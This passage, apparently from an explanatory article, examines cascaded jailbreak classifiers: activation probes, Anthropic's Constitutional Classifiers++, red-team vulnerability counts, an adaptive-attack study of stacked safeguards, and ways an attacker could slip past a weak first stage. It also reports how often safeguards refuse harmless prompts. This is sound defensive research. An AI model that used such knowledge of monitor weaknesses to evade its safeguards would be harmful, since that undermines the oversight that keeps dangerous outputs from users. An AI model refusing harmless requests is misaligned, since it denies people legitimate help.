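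The two classifiers had different weaknesses. The probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, compared with 8.7% for Flash, but it missed 26.3% of attacks spread over several turns, compared with 13.5% for Flash. These averages don't show whether the two missed the same requests.

A second stage may help even if it is the weaker classifier. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) is about detecting high-stakes conversations, which are not necessarily forbidden. Its cascade, a probe followed by a language model, did better than either part alone, even when the language model was small and did worse than the probe. The cascade did nearly as well as the strongest single classifier, a prompted 70-billion-parameter model, with much less computation.

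### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham and colleagues, describes an Anthropic system that combines a cascade with an ensemble. The paper also covers the versions that led to this system.

The previous generation of classifiers checked the request and the reply separately. A reply may look harmless unless the classifier also sees what the user asked. If the homework helper writes "Anna was ill on Monday and could not come to school", it could be helping a parent write a note or a pupil forge one. The researchers therefore trained an exchange classifier, which judges the reply in the context of the request as the model writes it. This used 50% more compute than the previous generation.

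To reduce compute, they built a cascade of two separate classifiers, with no probe. The first used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. By the formula above, the cascade used an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the second stage's compute, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that. The exchange classifier used 5.4 times as much compute as the whole system, but a newer, more efficient second-stage model would have cut compute threefold by itself.

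The first stage used most of the remaining compute, so the final system replaces it with a linear probe on the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The second stage is a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. When the probe escalates an exchange, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

A negative score from the second stage therefore doesn't automatically cancel a flag. If the probe gives 3 and the second-stage classifier gives −2, the final score is 0.75, which is still on the harmful side of zero.

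The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with each of those answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Relative cost | Attempts by human testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
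| Previous generation | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cascade without probes | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final system uses less than one-fortieth of the exchange classifier's computation. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the system adds about 1% to computation on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

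### What the tests measured

The final system's refusal rate comes from the month-long trial on live traffic. The trial ran in shadow mode, so the classifiers' verdicts didn't affect users. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate can't be much higher than 0.05%. But the paper gives no labels for this traffic, so the trial doesn't show what share of real harmful requests the system catches.

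Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of its original classifiers. It is about a third lower than the 0.073% in the table. The cascade without probes refused slightly less than the final system.

Paid testers spent 1,736 hours attacking the final version, and none found an attack that got it to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail the unguarded model gave. It had the lowest vulnerability rate of the four systems, at 0.005 per thousand attempts, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. If the final version were only as robust as the previous generation, and every attempt were equally likely to succeed, a result at least this favourable would still occur about 15% of the time. The questions, rewards and protected models also changed between tests. The evidence for the large saving in computation is therefore stronger than the evidence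 for improved robustness.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the errors of probes and separate classifiers on about 7,000 attack exchanges. All came from testers whose exchanges had never been used for training, so the attacks were unseen, though their subject was familiar. The researchers set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations and compared how the classifiers ranked the attacks. The probe and the small separate classifier agreed less in their rankings than two separate classifiers did. Averaging the probe with the small classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the two separate classifiers, although the probe needs far less computation.

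This is good evidence that the probe adds information. The researchers picked the weights for each average on the test data, which favours the averages over single classifiers, but equal weights did nearly as well when they averaged the probe with the small classifier. The rankings are weaker evidence, because two classifiers can disagree about which attacks are most obvious and still miss the same difficult ones. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so the comparison doesn't test whether someone could find a request that gets past both.

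### Stacked safeguards under adaptive attack

Attackers can evade some probes, although Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an older open model, using an automated attacker that adapted its prompts to each one. A linear probe on a middle layer blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful requests but none of the prompts adapted to it. It also blocked at most 30 of 700 prompts adapted to other safeguards or to the unguarded model. Anthropic's probe reads every layer of a much more capable model, so it may be harder to evade.

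They also attacked combinations of safeguards. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded against each combination. The prediction for a combination counts the requests for which the attacker had beaten each safeguard in it separately.

| Safeguards combined | Best one alone | Predicted together | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text and filter for odd tokens | 72% | 65% | 72% |
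| Probes on two layers | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe and a prompt encouraging refusal | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Odd-token filter and a vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 59% | 66% |
| All six safeguards except the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |

No pair did better than its stronger member alone, and the six safeguards together produced less than half of the predicted improvement. The guard model was so effective against this attack that it is impossible to tell from the last row whether the other six added anything. None of the pairs combined a probe with the guard model, the combination closest to Anthropic's design, so these results don't contradict Anthropic's.

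The seven safeguards refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts between them when tested separately, and 83 when combined, including 23 that none had refused alone. The extra refusals arise because some of the safeguards change the prompt or the way the model replies. A cascade of classifiers that only read the exchange does not add refusals in this way.

High correlations between safeguards are hard to interpret because two classifiers can appear to share a weakness when an attack simply works better on certain requests. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice with no safeguard, the correlation between the two sets of successful requests was 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation measurably above this. Much of the overlap came from the requests themselves, because the model answered some harmful requests more readily than others.

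### Requests that never reach the second stage

If the first stage of a cascade clears an unfamiliar request, no other classifier checks it. Suppose the homework helper's first stage is a probe trained on essay requests, and its second is a language model with the school's full rules in its prompt. The language model would flag a request for a forged absence note, but it never receives the request if the probe gives it a low score. If the probe escalates 98% of familiar harmful requests but only 50% of unfamiliar ones, and the language model catches 90% of what it receives, the cascade catches 88% of the familiar requests and 45% of the unfamiliar ones. A better language model could raise the 45% to 50% at most.

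Cunningham and colleagues warned in 2025 that an attacker could exploit a weak first stage by making it confident that a harmful prompt is harmless. In their experiments, the classifiers judged only the prompt. In the later production system, the probe keeps scoring while the model replies, so it can still escalate an exchange if the reply becomes suspicious.

A provider could also send the second stage a random sample of the requests that the first stage passes. Sampling 1% adds only 0.01 × c₂ to the average cost, but it finds rare failures slowly. If 100 in every million requests are harmful and the first stage passes half of them, the sample will contain an average of one missed harmful request per two million requests.

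Anthropic measured these results itself, and they cover a few kinds of severe harm for which it could write detailed training data. They are weak evidence of how a similar cascade would handle fraud, harassment, or a harm that no one had thought to include. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports an automated attack that succeeded against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, though it does not specify that this was the newer version. It recommends that providers also look for suspicious patterns across many requests.
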